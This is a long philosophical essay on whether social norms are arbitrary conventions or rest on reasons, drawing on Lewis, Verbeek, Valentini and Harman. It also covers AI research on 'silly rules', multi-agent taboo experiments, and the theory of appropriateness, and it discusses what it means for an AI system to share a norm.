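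Hume thought that a certain "form of words" binds a speaker only because of a convention. Suppose Ann says "I promise" when a neighbour asks her to feed the cat, and the neighbour leaves for a week. A different phrase or a handshake could have served the same purpose. But Ann knew how her neighbour would take the words, so if she doesn't feed the cat, she has let down someone who relied on her.

Men traditionally take their hats off in a church and cover their heads in a synagogue. Like the sextons' two lantern codes, these customs use opposite signs for the same message, which here is respect. A tourist who breaks the custom without knowing it has only made a mistake, but someone who knows it and ignores it is being disrespectful, and everyone present can see that.

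Even the ban on murder varies in its details. Verbeek (2008), in *Conventions and Moral Norms*, points out that societies have to decide who counts as innocent, whether voluntary euthanasia is murder, and whether the ban applies to rulers as well as private citizens. But a detail can vary without being arbitrary. A ban that exempts the king protects his subjects less well than one that doesn't, so the two are not equally good alternatives, unlike driving on the left and driving on the right.

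### From convention to norm

Lewis argued that conventions tend to become norms because, other things being equal, people ought to do what satisfies both their own preferences and other people's. Gilbert considers normativity essential to conventions, and she replied that Lewis's definition leaves it out. On her view, rational people could keep up a convention of his kind without treating it as a norm or blaming anyone who broke it.

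The structure of Lewis's argument supports her complaint about the definition. The word "ought" comes from the premise about satisfying preferences, which is neither part of the definition nor a convention. Without that premise, the argument would show only what people do, expect and want.

It is also unclear what kind of "ought" a convention produces. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people will say "You really ought to send a thank-you note" whatever the guest wants. The obligation therefore doesn't seem to depend on the guest's goals, but breaking a rule of etiquette isn't necessarily immoral.

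Verbeek thinks Lewis exaggerated even the tendency to criticize people who break conventions. By convention, a yellow sticker with a skull and bones marks a bottle of poison. Someone who instead writes POISON on the bottle in clear, luminous letters breaks the convention but need not expect criticism, probably because the letters warn people as well as the sticker would. People mind a breach more when it defeats the convention's purpose.

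Verbeek is more optimistic about extending Lewis's analysis to rules that people are tempted to break. Hume described two farmers who could each use the other's help at harvest. In Verbeek's version, each gets 2 if both help and 1 if neither does. If only one helps, the helper gets 0 and the other gets 3. Each payoff is 1 higher than in the example of the two neighbours with the drainage ditch. In a single harvest, neither farmer has a reason to help.

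Now suppose that after each harvest there is a probability *p* that the farmers will face the same choice again. One farmer plays "tit-for-tat", which means helping the first time and then copying whatever the other did last. If the other farmer always helps, that farmer can expect a total of

2 + 2*p* + 2*p*² + … = 2/(1 − *p*)

A farmer who never helps gets 3 the first time and 1 each time after that, for a total of 2 + 1/(1 − *p*). Helping is better if *p* is above one half. (Verbeek puts the threshold at one third, but the formulas in the paper give one half.) When *p* is 0.9, helping earns 20 and never helping earns 12.

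Under tit-for-tat, if one farmer fails to help by accident, the two then take turns refusing. Verbeek therefore considers a rule, taken from Sugden, about "good standing". A farmer who wrongly withholds help loses good standing, and regains it by helping for one season without getting help in return. A community could require two or three seasons instead, so the length of the penance is partly arbitrary, but by the same arithmetic a farmer would accept two seasons only if *p* were above about 0.71. A community in which nobody ever helps would also be stable.

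The farmers' rule has the same content as a familiar moral rule, to help those who help you. A farmer whose neighbour took help and gave none would feel resentful, and would think the resentment was *justified*. A second convention, requiring people to criticise rule-breakers, could be used to explain this, but then a third would have to require them to enforce the second, and so on. Verbeek prefers to explain the resentment through trustworthiness and fairness, because a fair person does not let down others who are relying on them.

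Verbeek concludes that justifying a convention is different from justifying compliance with it. Lewis's theory cannot show that a community was right to adopt one season of penance instead of two. But once the rule is in force, each member has good reason to follow it, because the others expect it and will act accordingly. The distinction is useful, but the reason game theory gives for complying is self-interest. Taking a neighbour's help and giving none back is wrong because it is untrustworthy and unfair.

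### When no one is harmed

On this view, a convention changes the facts, and ordinary moral principles then make it wrong to break the convention. Drivers should keep right because they shouldn't endanger people, and people should pay taxes because they shouldn't take advantage of others' contributions. Valentini (2024), in *Do Socially Constructed Norms have Moral Force?*, calls this the deflationary view because the rule has no moral force of its own.

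The view doesn't easily explain why a breach that does no damage can be wrong. Suppose a camper leaves a cooking pot outside a tent and goes off for the day. A stranger cooks lunch in it, washes it and puts it back. The camper has lost nothing, but most people would say the stranger should have asked. Valentini also feels obliged to take off her shoes in a Hindu temple, even if they have never touched the street.

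Valentini argues that breaking an arbitrary rule can be wrong because people should respect one another's commitments. On this account, a norm exists when enough people in a group believe in a rule and are committed to having it as a general standard. Someone who ignores the rule disrespects those people, even if nobody is any worse off. The obligation applies only if the commitments are authentic and morally permissible, and respecting them is not too burdensome. Even then, other considerations can outweigh it.

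Nieswandt (2024), in *Must I Honor Your Convictions?*, doubts that other people's commitments create duties at all. Her example is a neighbour who parades down the street every morning wearing only the national flag and would like passers-by to stand briefly to attention. The neighbour is sincere, the request is harmless and standing still takes very little effort, but Nieswandt thinks nobody has even a weak duty to do it. If they did, it would also be puzzling that Valentini's account is about *shared* norms, since the neighbour's commitment is as genuine as a congregation's.

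Nieswandt also objects that Valentini's conditions on which commitments deserve respect explain most of the theory's verdicts. In one of Valentini's examples, an apprentice baker is committed to racist views and refuses to serve customers from ethnic minorities. Valentini says that the master baker need not respect this commitment because it is impermissible. Nieswandt replies that this verdict comes from a belief in human equality, not from respect for commitments. That is true, but we can use one theory to explain why acceptable norms bind people and others to determine which norms are acceptable.

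The flag parade is the more serious problem. Valentini could accept that people have a very slight reason to humour the neighbour, but a stronger one in the temple because the worshippers' commitment is more central to their lives. But then the shared norm matters only as a sign of what people care about. A deflationist could say much the same about the temple, where wearing shoes would upset the worshippers. The borrowed pot is harder for a deflationist to explain, since its owner may never find out.

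However, both accounts derive the obligation from a principle that is not a convention, either "do not endanger people" or "respect people's commitments", as the argument Monti sets out requires.

### Unjust conventions

A convention can coordinate people well and still treat some of them badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a game in which two people want to have dinner together but prefer different restaurants. Eating together at Luigi's is worth 2 to A and 1 to B, eating together at Fabio's is worth 1 to A and 2 to B, and eating apart is worth 0 to both. Suppose A is a man and B is a woman, and couples in their town always go where the man prefers. If B goes to Fabio's alone, she gets 0 instead of 1, so she has a reason to go to Luigi's.

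They could do better by tossing a coin each week to decide where they both eat. They would always eat together, and each would average 1.5. B can't do this alone, because A has to follow the coin too. So she has a reason to go to Luigi's tonight but can still object to the custom, and that reason would disappear if A agreed to the coin. A benefits from the custom and could offer to toss the coin any week, so the need to coordinate is a poor excuse for him to keep it.

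An unjust rule can still protect people. If a country required carts to give way to noblemen's coaches at every crossing, a cart driver who refused could cause a crash and injure the passengers in both vehicles. That risk is a good reason to give way, but not to approve of the rule or help enforce it when no coach is near.

In a slave society, people publicly accept the rules of slavery, but Valentini's conditions rule out any obligation to respect them. Commitments to owning people are impermissible, and if enslaved people support the rules only because of coercion or brainwashing, their commitments are not authentic. An enslaved person may still have a strong reason to obey, such as the threat of a whipping or reprisals against family, but such threats don't make it wrong to run away.

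Honour codes are a less clear-cut case. Testini (2025), in *When in Rome…*, describes cultures whose norms permit or require violence in response to an insult. These norms can deter attacks and keep feuds from escalating, and they help give people's lives meaning. Testini uses them to challenge the philosopher David Owens, who argues in *Bound by Convention* (2022) that some norms bind people because being bound by them is good in itself. For example, a daughter may need her father to *owe* her his help. Honour codes seem to provide this kind of good too, so Owens needs another test to exclude them.

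A man who ignores an insult in such a culture might expose his family to attack. That risk gives him a reason to protect them, and perhaps to show strength. But the risk would justify killing the person who insulted him only if killing in defence of his family were justified anyway, so the code itself does not make the killing permissible.

### Rules with no material point

The Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil, have strict rules about arrows. Men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing their arrows. They use only dark feathers, smoke every part over a grill and keep the arrows warm. On nine hunting trips in one season, they carried 402 arrows but used only nine, and they shot most of their game with a shotgun. One man makes his arrows much too long and decorates them with bright feathers. The others mock him, and he is the only man who does not socialise with the village.

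In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) call rules like these "silly rules", meaning that following them gives nobody else a direct material benefit, however much they matter to the people who follow them. They argue that silly rules can still help a group, because each one gives people another chance to see whether their neighbours enforce rules at all.

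In their model, members of a group repeatedly go through the following steps:

1. The computer pairs members at random. One member of each pair is the possible victim of a rule violation and the other is a bystander.
2. Some members are punishers, who as bystanders always punish violations. They pay a small cost in every interaction to signal this, and the others see the signal.
3. An outsider obeys the rule if the bystander is a punisher and breaks it if not.
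4. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 when the outsider obeys and loses 1 when the outsider doesn't. If the rule is silly, the victim gains and loses nothing.
5. Each member updates an estimate of how many members are punishers, then stays or leaves for good. Leaving is worth 0.

Apart from the burden of signaling, staying in the group is worthwhile if more than half the members are punishers. In this model, silly rules add interactions without replacing important rules. If nine in ten interactions involve silly rules, a member sees ten bystanders, instead of one, for every important interaction.

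This helps most when people are unsure of one another. Suppose a member of a long-settled group thinks 60% of the others are punishers, based on evidence equivalent to 50 encounters. Meeting one non-punisher lowers the estimate only to 59%. If the evidence is equivalent to just two encounters, the same meeting lowers it to 40%, and leaving begins to seem sensible. Without silly rules, the member can learn more only by risking a loss of 1, whereas with many silly rules the member learns mostly from interactions in which nothing is at stake.

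Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if signaling is free and nearly all interactions are silly, members lose almost nothing to this uncertainty. In their proof, a member watches 1/√(1 − *d*) interactions before deciding, where *d* is the share that are silly. If *d* is 0.9999, the member watches 100 interactions, of which on average only 0.01 are important, so the member can learn a lot while risking very little.

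They then simulated 1,000 groups of 100 members for each setting. In settled groups where 60% were punishers, silly rules were only a burden, and at a signaling cost of 0.02 the groups with the most silly rules collapsed quickly. A punisher gains 0.1 on average from each important interaction, because victims gain 0.2 on average and each member is the victim half the time. If nine in ten interactions are silly, the punisher goes through ten interactions for each important one and loses 0.02 in each, so it loses 0.2 in total to gain 0.1.

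The results reversed when signaling was only a small burden and something had shaken the members' confidence, although 60% of them were still punishers. About 75% of the groups in which nine of every ten interactions involved silly rules lasted through 250 rounds of important interactions, with an average of 50 members. Groups with fewer silly rules either collapsed or lost most of their members before stabilising. When the true share of punishers was only 40%, groups with many silly rules broke up sooner, which was better for their members because they were losing by staying.

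In the model, anyone who punishes violations of silly rules also punishes violations of important ones, so enforcement of a dress code is perfect evidence that people will stop a robbery. In a real village, the neighbours might enforce the dress code but do nothing about a man who beats his wife, and a newcomer who relied on that enforcement as evidence would be badly misled.

The model also leaves out the burden of obeying. The people who obey or break the rules are outsiders to the group, so the model doesn't count their losses. One of the paper's examples of a silly rule is a requirement to cover one's head in public. That rule is hard on a woman who hates the covering or who risks a beating for going without it. The benefits of silly rules in the simulations therefore don't justify rules that heavily burden the people who have to follow them.

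### A taboo on a harmless berry

Silly rules might also help people learn how to enforce rules. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this idea in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), using programs that learned by trial and error in a simple video game. Eight agents at a time, drawn from a population of 12, moved around a small world with 24 kinds of berry. Each berry was worth 4 points, but one kind was poisonous. A hundred steps after an agent ate it, other berries became worth only 1 point to that agent. By then the agent had usually eaten many other berries, so it was hard to learn which kind was poisonous.

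Agents could also zap one another with a beam. The agent that fired it lost 20 points, and the target lost 35. In some versions of the game, eating certain berries was taboo. The other agents saw anyone who ate one change colour, and an agent that zapped the offender gained 15 points overall instead of losing 20. Köster and colleagues compared three conditions: no taboo, a taboo on the poisonous berry, and taboos on both the poisonous berry and a harmless one. They trained 15 separate populations in each of the two conditions with taboos.

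Agents with no taboo never learned to avoid the poison. In both of the other conditions they did, because a zap soon after the meal was much easier to learn from than a delayed loss. The groups with the extra, pointless taboo did best for part of the training. When the researchers divided training into ten periods, these groups earned significantly more points in the fourth, fifth and sixth, even after subtracting the cost of all the punishment. (The result for the sixth period does not survive a correction for making ten comparisons.)

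The second taboo seems to have helped by giving agents more practice at punishing, since chasing and zapping an offender takes the same skills whichever berry the offender ate. Agents had to learn to avoid each kind of forbidden berry separately, and they learned faster once others were punishing reliably. Late in training, groups with two forbidden kinds of berry ate fewer forbidden berries in total than groups with one.

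To check this, Köster and colleagues put single agents in an empty room with one berry or one offender. Agents trained with both taboos were quicker to punish the offender and more inclined to avoid the poisonous berry. Among populations with one taboo, those that punished more early in training tended to be poisoned less later (a correlation of −0.79). With two taboos the correlation was only −0.39, which could easily be due to chance.

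*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), an earlier paper by the same team, reports another benefit. Some populations with only the useful taboo went back to zapping innocent agents after they had learned not to, but none with the extra taboo did. The extra taboo tended to help more when the poison took longer to act or there were more kinds of berry, though the pattern was uneven.

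These results show that a pointless rule can help a group learn to enforce a useful one. They don't show that human societies have silly rules for this reason, as Köster and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers decided which berries were taboo and rewarded agents for punishing offenders, so the experiment cannot explain where taboos come from or why people bother to enforce them. Agents also gave up little by obeying the pointless taboo, which ruled out one harmless berry among 24.

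### AI systems that skip the silly rules

One danger of an AI system ignoring silly rules is that it could mistake an important rule for a silly one. Some Latin American groups add a handful of ash to the pot when they cook maize, and usually explain it only as a tradition. According to the 2020 paper, the ash helps the body absorb niacin, which prevents pellagra, a disease that can be fatal. An AI cook that watched them for a month would see no benefit from the ash and might leave it out.

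Even an AI that correctly classifies a rule as arbitrary could cause trouble by ignoring it, if people judge their group by how its members treat small rules. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ask whether large numbers of artificial agents that ignored silly rules, such as self-driving cars on a highway, would make a group less robust. They leave the question open, but arithmetic with their model suggests how this could happen. Suppose 25 robots join a group of 100 people, 60 of whom punish violations of any rule, and the robots enforce only the important rules. Now 85 of the 125 members, or 68%, enforce important rules, so the group is safer than before. But only 60, or 48%, enforce silly rules. If nine in ten interactions involve silly rules, people meet a punisher just 50% of the time and would see no advantage in staying. People could avoid this mistake if they knew which members were robots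 and which rules the robots enforced.

This reason for following arbitrary rules is weaker than the reasons that apply to driving and promising, where ignoring the rule directly harms or misleads someone. It depends on a simplified model, and it would not justify helping to enforce a rule that oppresses people. But even a weak reason may be enough when a custom is harmless and takes little effort to follow, and people caring about the custom is another reason to follow it.

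An AI system also shouldn't treat every rule it sees people enforce as equally important. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that when following all the rules becomes too burdensome, a system that made no distinction would cut back equally on all of them, when it should compromise on the silly ones first. A robot that makes arrows for the Awá should normally use dark feathers and smoke the arrows, but if someone needed an arrow at once to feed their family, it should hand one over without smoking it.

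## The view that all norms are conventions

A sceptic could reject the division between conventions and norms backed by reasons. On this view, the rule against running people over is as much a convention as driving on the right, and it looks different only because nearly every society has adopted it.

The philosopher Gilbert Harman held a view of this kind. He argued in 1975 that morality arises when a group of people reach a tacit understanding about how to treat one another, and that judgments of right and wrong make sense only in relation to such an understanding. In *What Is Moral Relativism?*, Harman (1978) compares calling an act wrong with calling a man tall. George may be tall for a man but not for a basketball player, and it makes no sense to ask whether he is tall without some comparison.

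### Morality as a bargain

Most people think it is worse to harm someone than to fail to help them. For example, a surgeon may not kill one patient and use the organs to save several others. Harman explained this as the outcome of bargaining between people with different amounts of power and wealth. Everyone can be hurt, so rich and poor both gain if all agree not to hurt one another. An agreement to help would mostly benefit the poor and weak, so the rich and strong accept only a limited duty to help.

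Even if the rule against harm arose this way, it isn't arbitrary. Bargainers almost anywhere would agree on some version of it, and a rule that encouraged harm would have served them worse. It would resemble keeping right on the road only in that each person agrees to it on condition that others do.

*Reply to Harman* (1980) objects that people who accepted this explanation would lose faith in the duties it explains. Someone who learned that the duty to help is weak only because the rich refused anything stronger would probably stop thinking that it ought to be weak. Harman answered that this objection assumes relativism is false, and the *Reply* grants the point. The objection therefore doesn't refute him, but it does show a difference between the duty to help and a convention like driving on the right. A driver who learns that Americans keep right because of a historical accident has no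 reason to doubt that they should keep right tomorrow.

### What different customs prove

Harman thought that establishing relativism takes more than differences in custom. In his example, Jack ought to drive on the left in England and Mary ought to drive on the right in France, but both may be subject to the same principle, that people ought to drive on the side that law and custom require. A shared principle could also explain differences in etiquette, property and family duties. A relativist needs a case in which a moral demand applies to one person and not to another, and no deeper moral demand on both of them explains the difference.

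Harman derived such cases from two assumptions:

1. A moral demand applies to a person only if the person accepts it, or fails to accept it only because of ignorance, poor reasoning or a defect such as irrationality or mental illness.
2. Some people reject a demand that applies to others without any such ignorance or defect, and neither side accepts a deeper demand that would explain the difference.

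In support of the second assumption, Harman suggested that some professional criminals have no qualms about killing for gain and are neither confused nor ill. If both assumptions are true, the demand not to kill does not apply to these criminals. He accepted this conclusion, and thought it a misuse of language to judge people by a morality they do not share.

The first assumption is the more doubtful one. Harman defended it by arguing that a moral demand, unlike a legal one, always gives a person a compelling reason to act, and that people have such a reason only if sound reasoning could lead them to act on it. His opponents distinguish reasons that could motivate someone from reasons that justify an act, a distinction Harman called ad hoc. But the victim's death counts against pulling the trigger whether or not any argument could make the killer care. Harman could decline to call it a reason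 *for the killer*, but it would still count against the act if nobody accepted a rule against killing.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) names Jesse Prinz, David Velleman and David Wong as other defenders of relativism, and notes that many philosophers are quite critical of it. Boghossian, himself a critic of relativism, rejects one argument against it in *Establishing Moral Norms by Convention*. The argument, from Maria Baghramian and Annalisa Coliva, is that people can invent football by agreeing on rules, but could not negotiate a morality unless they already had moral ideas. However, a group could establish a norm without words, by punishing those who break it, resenting them and teaching children to obey. Even if evolution had made everyone believe that torturing people for fun is wrong, the shared belief would not prove that there are objective values.

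### The theory of appropriateness

A team led by Joel Leibo at Google DeepMind has built a general theory of norms around this kind of wordless enforcement. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues suppose that each person's brain contains something like a language model, and that people act by predicting what comes next, much as a model continues a text. In effect, people ask themselves what kind of situation this is, what kind of person they are, and what a person like that does in a situation like this.

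*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with Alice, who sees an apple and a banana on a table. If she remembers that she is hungry and likes apples, she will probably eat the apple. If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save it for him, she will probably eat the banana. Remembering that eating apples is forbidden would probably have a stronger effect, and that memory would come to mind whenever she saw an apple. She doesn't need to recall that she shouldn't eat a plate, because her network already contains that knowledge.

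The theory's idea of convention comes from Ruth Millikan, who defines a convention as a pattern that people copy because of precedent. Leibo and colleagues turn this into a test that replaces a fraction *f* of Alice's memories of people doing one thing in some situation with memories of people doing something else. If Alice is sensitive to convention, she becomes steadily more likely to do the other thing as *f* rises from 0 to 1.

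In this theory, a sanction is social information that makes an action less likely, or more likely if it expresses approval. It doesn't have to reward or punish anyone. Suppose Alice tells Bob that the prime minister behaved disgracefully. The prime minister never hears it, but Bob learns something about how prime ministers should behave. A behaviour is a norm when a large group of strangers has a convention of approving of it or disapproving of the alternative.

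Some norms are explicit, meaning people can state them as rules, and others are implicit, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation. A Bostonian who has just landed in Singapore must keep the rule "drive on the left" in mind. After years of practice, the driver follows the rule without thinking because it has become part of the driver's neural network. Leibo and colleagues compare the first stage to giving a language model an instruction and the second to changing its parameters by training. They hold that people usually follow the implicit norm when the two kinds conflict, and that repetition changes implicit norms but reflection does not.

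The driving game began with a table of payoffs, but none of this requires them. The researchers think this makes their theory simpler than theories based on rational choice, in which small changes to invented numbers can reverse a result. That complaint is fair, but their theory replaces a few invented numbers with a network that has already absorbed a whole culture, so it isn't obvious which account is simpler.

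### From alignment to living together

Leibo and colleagues think the concept of alignment belongs to a time when researchers expected powerful AI to emerge from systems that maximise a reward. One problem from 2016 was how to get a cleaning robot to throw away stray sweet wrappers but put stray phones aside for their owners. Writing a reward that covered all such common sense looked very difficult. A language model has already learned that somebody probably wants the phone back, and a developer can tell it to behave as a human janitor would.

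This works where janitors hand in lost phones, but where they customarily keep whatever they find, the same instruction could lead a robot to steal. To prevent that, a developer would have to give the robot a norm from some wider community or make it consider the owner's loss.

The group presented its argument to AI safety researchers in a 2025 essay. The essay compares society to a patchwork quilt, an image borrowed from the philosopher Richard Rorty. Religious groups, trade unions and professions have different values and will probably continue to, but conventions, courts, legislatures and habits of compromise stitch these groups together. Members of a parliament can pass laws while disagreeing about nearly everything, as long as they follow its procedures. The essay therefore proposes asking "How can we live together?" instead of asking how to align AI with human values.

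In practice, this would mean many specialised AI systems, each suited to its setting. A joke that is fine from a comedy-writing assistant may be out of place in technical support, and a single system for every setting tends to become bland. The company that supplies the underlying model would keep some basic safety limits in every system. The essay also recommends spreading power widely, so that no person, company or AI system can dominate the rest.

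Some readers objected that the essay attacked a position few people hold. They said most alignment researchers are not looking for an objective morality and would be glad to get an AI to share even the most basic human goals. The group answered that researchers often assume agreement without noticing. One well-known proposal, "coherent extrapolated volition", would have an AI do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up closer together. That proposal does assume that better thinking would remove some present disagreements, but an AI doesn't need to follow it to avoid killing people.

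### Testing the argument

Together, the theory and the essay suggest an argument against separating conventions from reason-backed norms:

1. The content of norms varies between cultures and is largely arbitrary.
2. People follow norms because of precedent and sanctions, and often supply reasons afterwards.
3. From inside a culture, people cannot reliably tell the important rules from the silly ones, because they punish violations of both in the same way.
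4. Standards of good reasoning are norms too, so they also vary between cultures.

If all this is true, nobody can say from a neutral position which norms rest on reasons, and an AI can only learn what each community treats as appropriate.

Norms do vary between societies, but the evidence of this isn't enough to show that all norms are conventions. Leibo and colleagues illustrate arbitrariness with the word "dog", handshakes, eating with the right hand and wearing black at funerals, which anyone would call conventions. Their evidence from moral dilemmas is more mixed. Most populations agree that saving more lives is better, but they differ over how to weigh young lives against old ones. As Harman saw, a shared principle can also produce different rules in different places.

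The claim about precedent may well be true of most behaviour, but it explains why people comply, not whether they should. If everyone in Alice's memory hit people who annoyed them, she would probably hit people too, but she would still have a reason not to. Similarly, the researchers note that Alice would probably eat a plate only if she remembered that this plate was edible. If that memory were false, she could still bite the plate, even though it was inedible.

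Every norm depends on a convention by definition, but this doesn't show that all norms are arbitrary conventions. The convention in the definition is a pattern of approval and disapproval. Whether a town responds to assault with a fine, a beating or exile is partly arbitrary, but it doesn't follow that the town could just as well have punished kindness.

The essay's point that important rules are hard to tell from silly ones is stronger. It cites research showing that foragers depend on techniques they don't understand, and the Latin American cooks who added ash to their maize didn't know that it prevented pellagra. But a family that left out the ash could fall ill whatever its neighbours thought of the custom, so the rule had a reason before anyone discovered it. Turiel's experiments with children also suggest that people have some ability to tell rules apart, although adults' judgments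 turned out to be less tidy. The difficulty is a reason to be cautious about dropping a rule that seems pointless, but it doesn't show that all rules have the same basis.

The claim about reasoning is the most ambitious, because it would undercut all these replies if it succeeded. Leibo and colleagues describe rationality as conformity to the standards that a community uses to judge arguments. They discuss a familiar puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people quickly answer that the ball costs 10 cents. The right answer is 5 cents, which, according to the theory, people reach through a longer chain of reasoning that they have learned to use. If a school taught "10 cents" and punished pupils who disagreed, "10 cents" would be the rational answer there by the theory's definition. But a customer who bought a 10-cent ball and a bat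 costing $1 more would still have to pay $1.20.

The researchers have a partial answer. Their account of rationality is meant to describe what communities do, and they accept that some communities, including scientific ones, use the physical world as the standard for which answers are correct. But a community that does this gives up control over the answer, because it can decide by convention to run an experiment but not what the result will be.

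### Reformers

In a society that punishes people for helping slaves escape, returning an escaped slave is a norm. An abolitionist who hides an escaped slave breaks this norm and says that it is wrong. If "wrong" meant only "against the norms here", the abolitionist would contradict the meaning of the word.

Leibo and colleagues explain how norms change, and they do not claim that existing norms are right. Reformers appeal to people's identities, as an abolitionist could appeal to the slaveholders' own religion. Groups with different norms also come into conflict, and collective action creates new precedents. In one experiment they cite, the whole group adopted a minority's convention once that minority passed about 25% of the group. This helps explain how a campaign succeeds, but a campaign to bring back slavery could pass the same threshold. To judge whether a change was an improvement,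 we need some other standard, such as what happens to the people who are enslaved.

The 2025 essay does judge norms by whether they let people live together without destructive conflict, which is a useful but incomplete standard. The essay mentions the federal enforcement of school desegregation in the United States as a case of state power making people obey a law they disliked. But segregation had lasted for decades and ending it provoked violent resistance, so someone who cared only about avoiding conflict would have had a reason to keep it. The essay also endorses condemning war crimes, but as a principle that particular political systems defend for practical reasons. The victims have a simpler reason to object, which they would still have if those systems collapsed.

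### Focal points for very different minds

An intermediate proposal, known as "Schelling goodness", treats moral agreement as a coordination problem but expects very different agents to reach the same solution. It builds on Thomas Schelling's focal points, such as Grand Central Station at noon. The thought experiment goes as follows:

1. Take a moral question with two possible answers, such as whether stealing is good or bad, other things being equal.
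2. Put it to members of every kind of successful civilisation, including alien and artificial ones, who have no shared history and cannot communicate.
3. Each tries to give the answer that most of the others will give, and all of them know that the others are doing the same.

The argument that they would choose "bad" is that if every part of a civilisation has to guard its resources against every other part, little is left for anything else, and nobody can plan far ahead. The same is true between groups and between whole civilisations. A case for "stealing is good" needs much more unusual circumstances. The respondents can all see this difference and expect the others to see it, so "bad" becomes the obvious choice. The proposal is not that everyone condemns stealing, or even that stealing *is* bad, and a civilisation of raiders could work out the most common answer and still go on raiding.

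This would work only if, among other things, the respondents understood the question in the same way. One critic pointed out that people who manage AI coding agents constantly shut them down and take back their resources, and that a civilisation organised like this might never see stealing as a moral issue. The proposal's author replied that if someone takes over an agent's work at nearly every step, it is odd to call it a separate agent. Another critic suggested that some civilisations would treat stealing from outsiders as a separate question and answer that it is good. The author replied that theft between groups does the same damage at a larger scale.

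The simple argument would also have to determine the answer. Suppose 20% of respondents favour "bad" for a simple reason, 10% favour "good" for a simple reason, and 70% favour "good" for a reason too complicated for humans to follow. Humans would probably guess "bad" and be wrong.

The choice of respondents also matters. The proposal gives the Eiffel Tower as an example of a focal point for a meeting in Paris, but one reader who had lived in Paris for most of his life first thought of the square in front of Notre-Dame. When he asked Google's Gemini, it chose the tower in English and the square in French. Either place would work if everyone went there. With stealing, however, "bad" stands out because stealing does harm. If the respondents did converge on that answer, their agreement would be evidence of a reason that existed before they were asked, so the focal point would not be arbitrary.

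That reason, however, is about what helps civilisations survive and grow, so it may not protect beings who contribute to neither. A critic suggested that the most common answer might let the powerful exploit the powerless. The author thought this unlikely, because most beings would want a rule that protected them if they ever became powerless. But a farmer will never become a pig, and the pig's suffering is a reason not to be cruel to it, whatever most civilisations would answer.

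## What it takes for an AI to share a norm

A self-driving car that keeps right in Boston seems to share a norm with the drivers around it, but "sharing" could mean any of four things:

1. The car acts as the norm requires.
2. It predicts that other drivers will do so too.
3. It acts for the reason behind the norm, and so keeps right because oncoming traffic does.
4. Others hold it to the norm, for example by taking it off the road if it keeps left.

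An AI can act as a norm requires without acting for the norm's reason, and it can predict that others will follow a norm without following it itself. The driving policies that Wang and colleagues trained kept to the correct side of the road in their home city, but they kept to the same side in a city where this meant a head-on crash. They had acted as the norm required at home, but not for its reason. Prediction can also be separate from compliance, as when a con artist predicts that other people will keep their promises and uses the prediction to cheat them.

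It is hard to tell whether a system acts for a reason. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) separates moral performance, producing acceptable outputs, from moral competence, producing them for morally appropriate reasons. A model may copy the form of moral reasoning from its training data, which Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't reliably reveal why it acted. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) examined 13 language models and found that some gave justifications from the top of a scale of moral development for choices that belonged near the bottom.

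*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) proposes challenging each step of a model's argument, on the theory that a mere imitation of reasoning will break down. But a model skilled at debate might withstand the questioning without acting on the reasons it gives, and many people who act for good reasons defend them badly.

For alignment, a less demanding test may be enough. On this test, a system acts for a reason if its behaviour depends on the fact that makes up the reason. The car keeps right for the right reason if it would keep left where other drivers do. It brakes for the right reason if it would brake for a pedestrian even where no one else did. Developers can test both without knowing whether the car cares about anyone.

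Whether others hold an AI to a norm depends largely on what people decide. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), AI agents can report one another for breaking norms, and a reported agent may be banned. Leibo and colleagues also consider machines that sanction people, such as an artificial teacher in charge of a class. But an agent can be punished without being responsible, and *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) argues that systems based on optimisation cannot bear responsibility at all. Courts and lawmakers can act before that question is settled. The legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield pointed out in her talk *Alignment is social* (2025) that courts could let people sue an AI agent as they sue a corporation, or lawmakers could require every agent to be traceable to a human who answers for it.

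### Lewis's clauses without preferences

Lewis defines convention in terms of what people do, expect and want. Philosophers disagree about whether AI systems have preferences, but much of the definition doesn't depend on whether they do.

| Lewis's clause | Can an AI meet it without having preferences? |
|---|---|
| Everyone conforms | Yes, because this concerns only behaviour |
| Everyone expects the others to conform | Yes, if a prediction that guides action counts as an expectation |
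| Preferences are roughly alike | No |
| Everyone wants general conformity | No |
| An alternative would have had the same support | Partly. Traffic could have kept left, but the support has to come from people who want things |
| All this is common knowledge | Partly. The AI can model what people know, but people also have to know what the AI will do |

One way to fill the gaps is to use the preferences of the people the AI serves. A robotaxi's passenger wants to avoid a crash and wants oncoming cars to keep right. On this reading, the passenger takes part in the convention, and the car is only the means. This reading works less well for an AI agent that runs an online shop for months and makes hundreds of choices its owner never thinks about.

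Lewis's 1975 revision is more helpful because it requires that expecting others to conform gives each person a good reason to conform too. The danger of a collision gives the car a good reason to keep right, whether or not the car wants anything. The revised definition still requires a preference for general conformity, so an AI without preferences would not fully meet it. But an AI that met the requirement about reasons would have changed sides with everyone else when Sweden switched, which it would not have done by copying precedent, as in Millikan's account.

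### A different target for each kind of norm

The case for treating the two kinds of norm differently in alignment can be set out in five steps:

1. The reason to follow a convention depends on what people in a place actually do.
2. What they do varies from place to place and changes over time.
3. The reason behind a reason-backed norm does not depend on what people do.
4. An AI aligned to a norm should act as the reasons for that norm require.
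5. So the target for a convention is a policy that takes local practice as an input, and the target for a reason-backed norm is a policy that holds when local practice changes.

In the driving game, *p* was the probability that an oncoming driver keeps right. The policy for the convention is to keep right if *p* is above one half and left if it is below. The policy for pedestrians is to brake whatever *p* is.

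A critic is most likely to reject the fourth step. Someone who thinks alignment means fitting in with a community would give the AI the single target of doing whatever the community approves of. That target gives the same results as the other two in Boston, but a different result in a town where drivers run people down and nobody objects.

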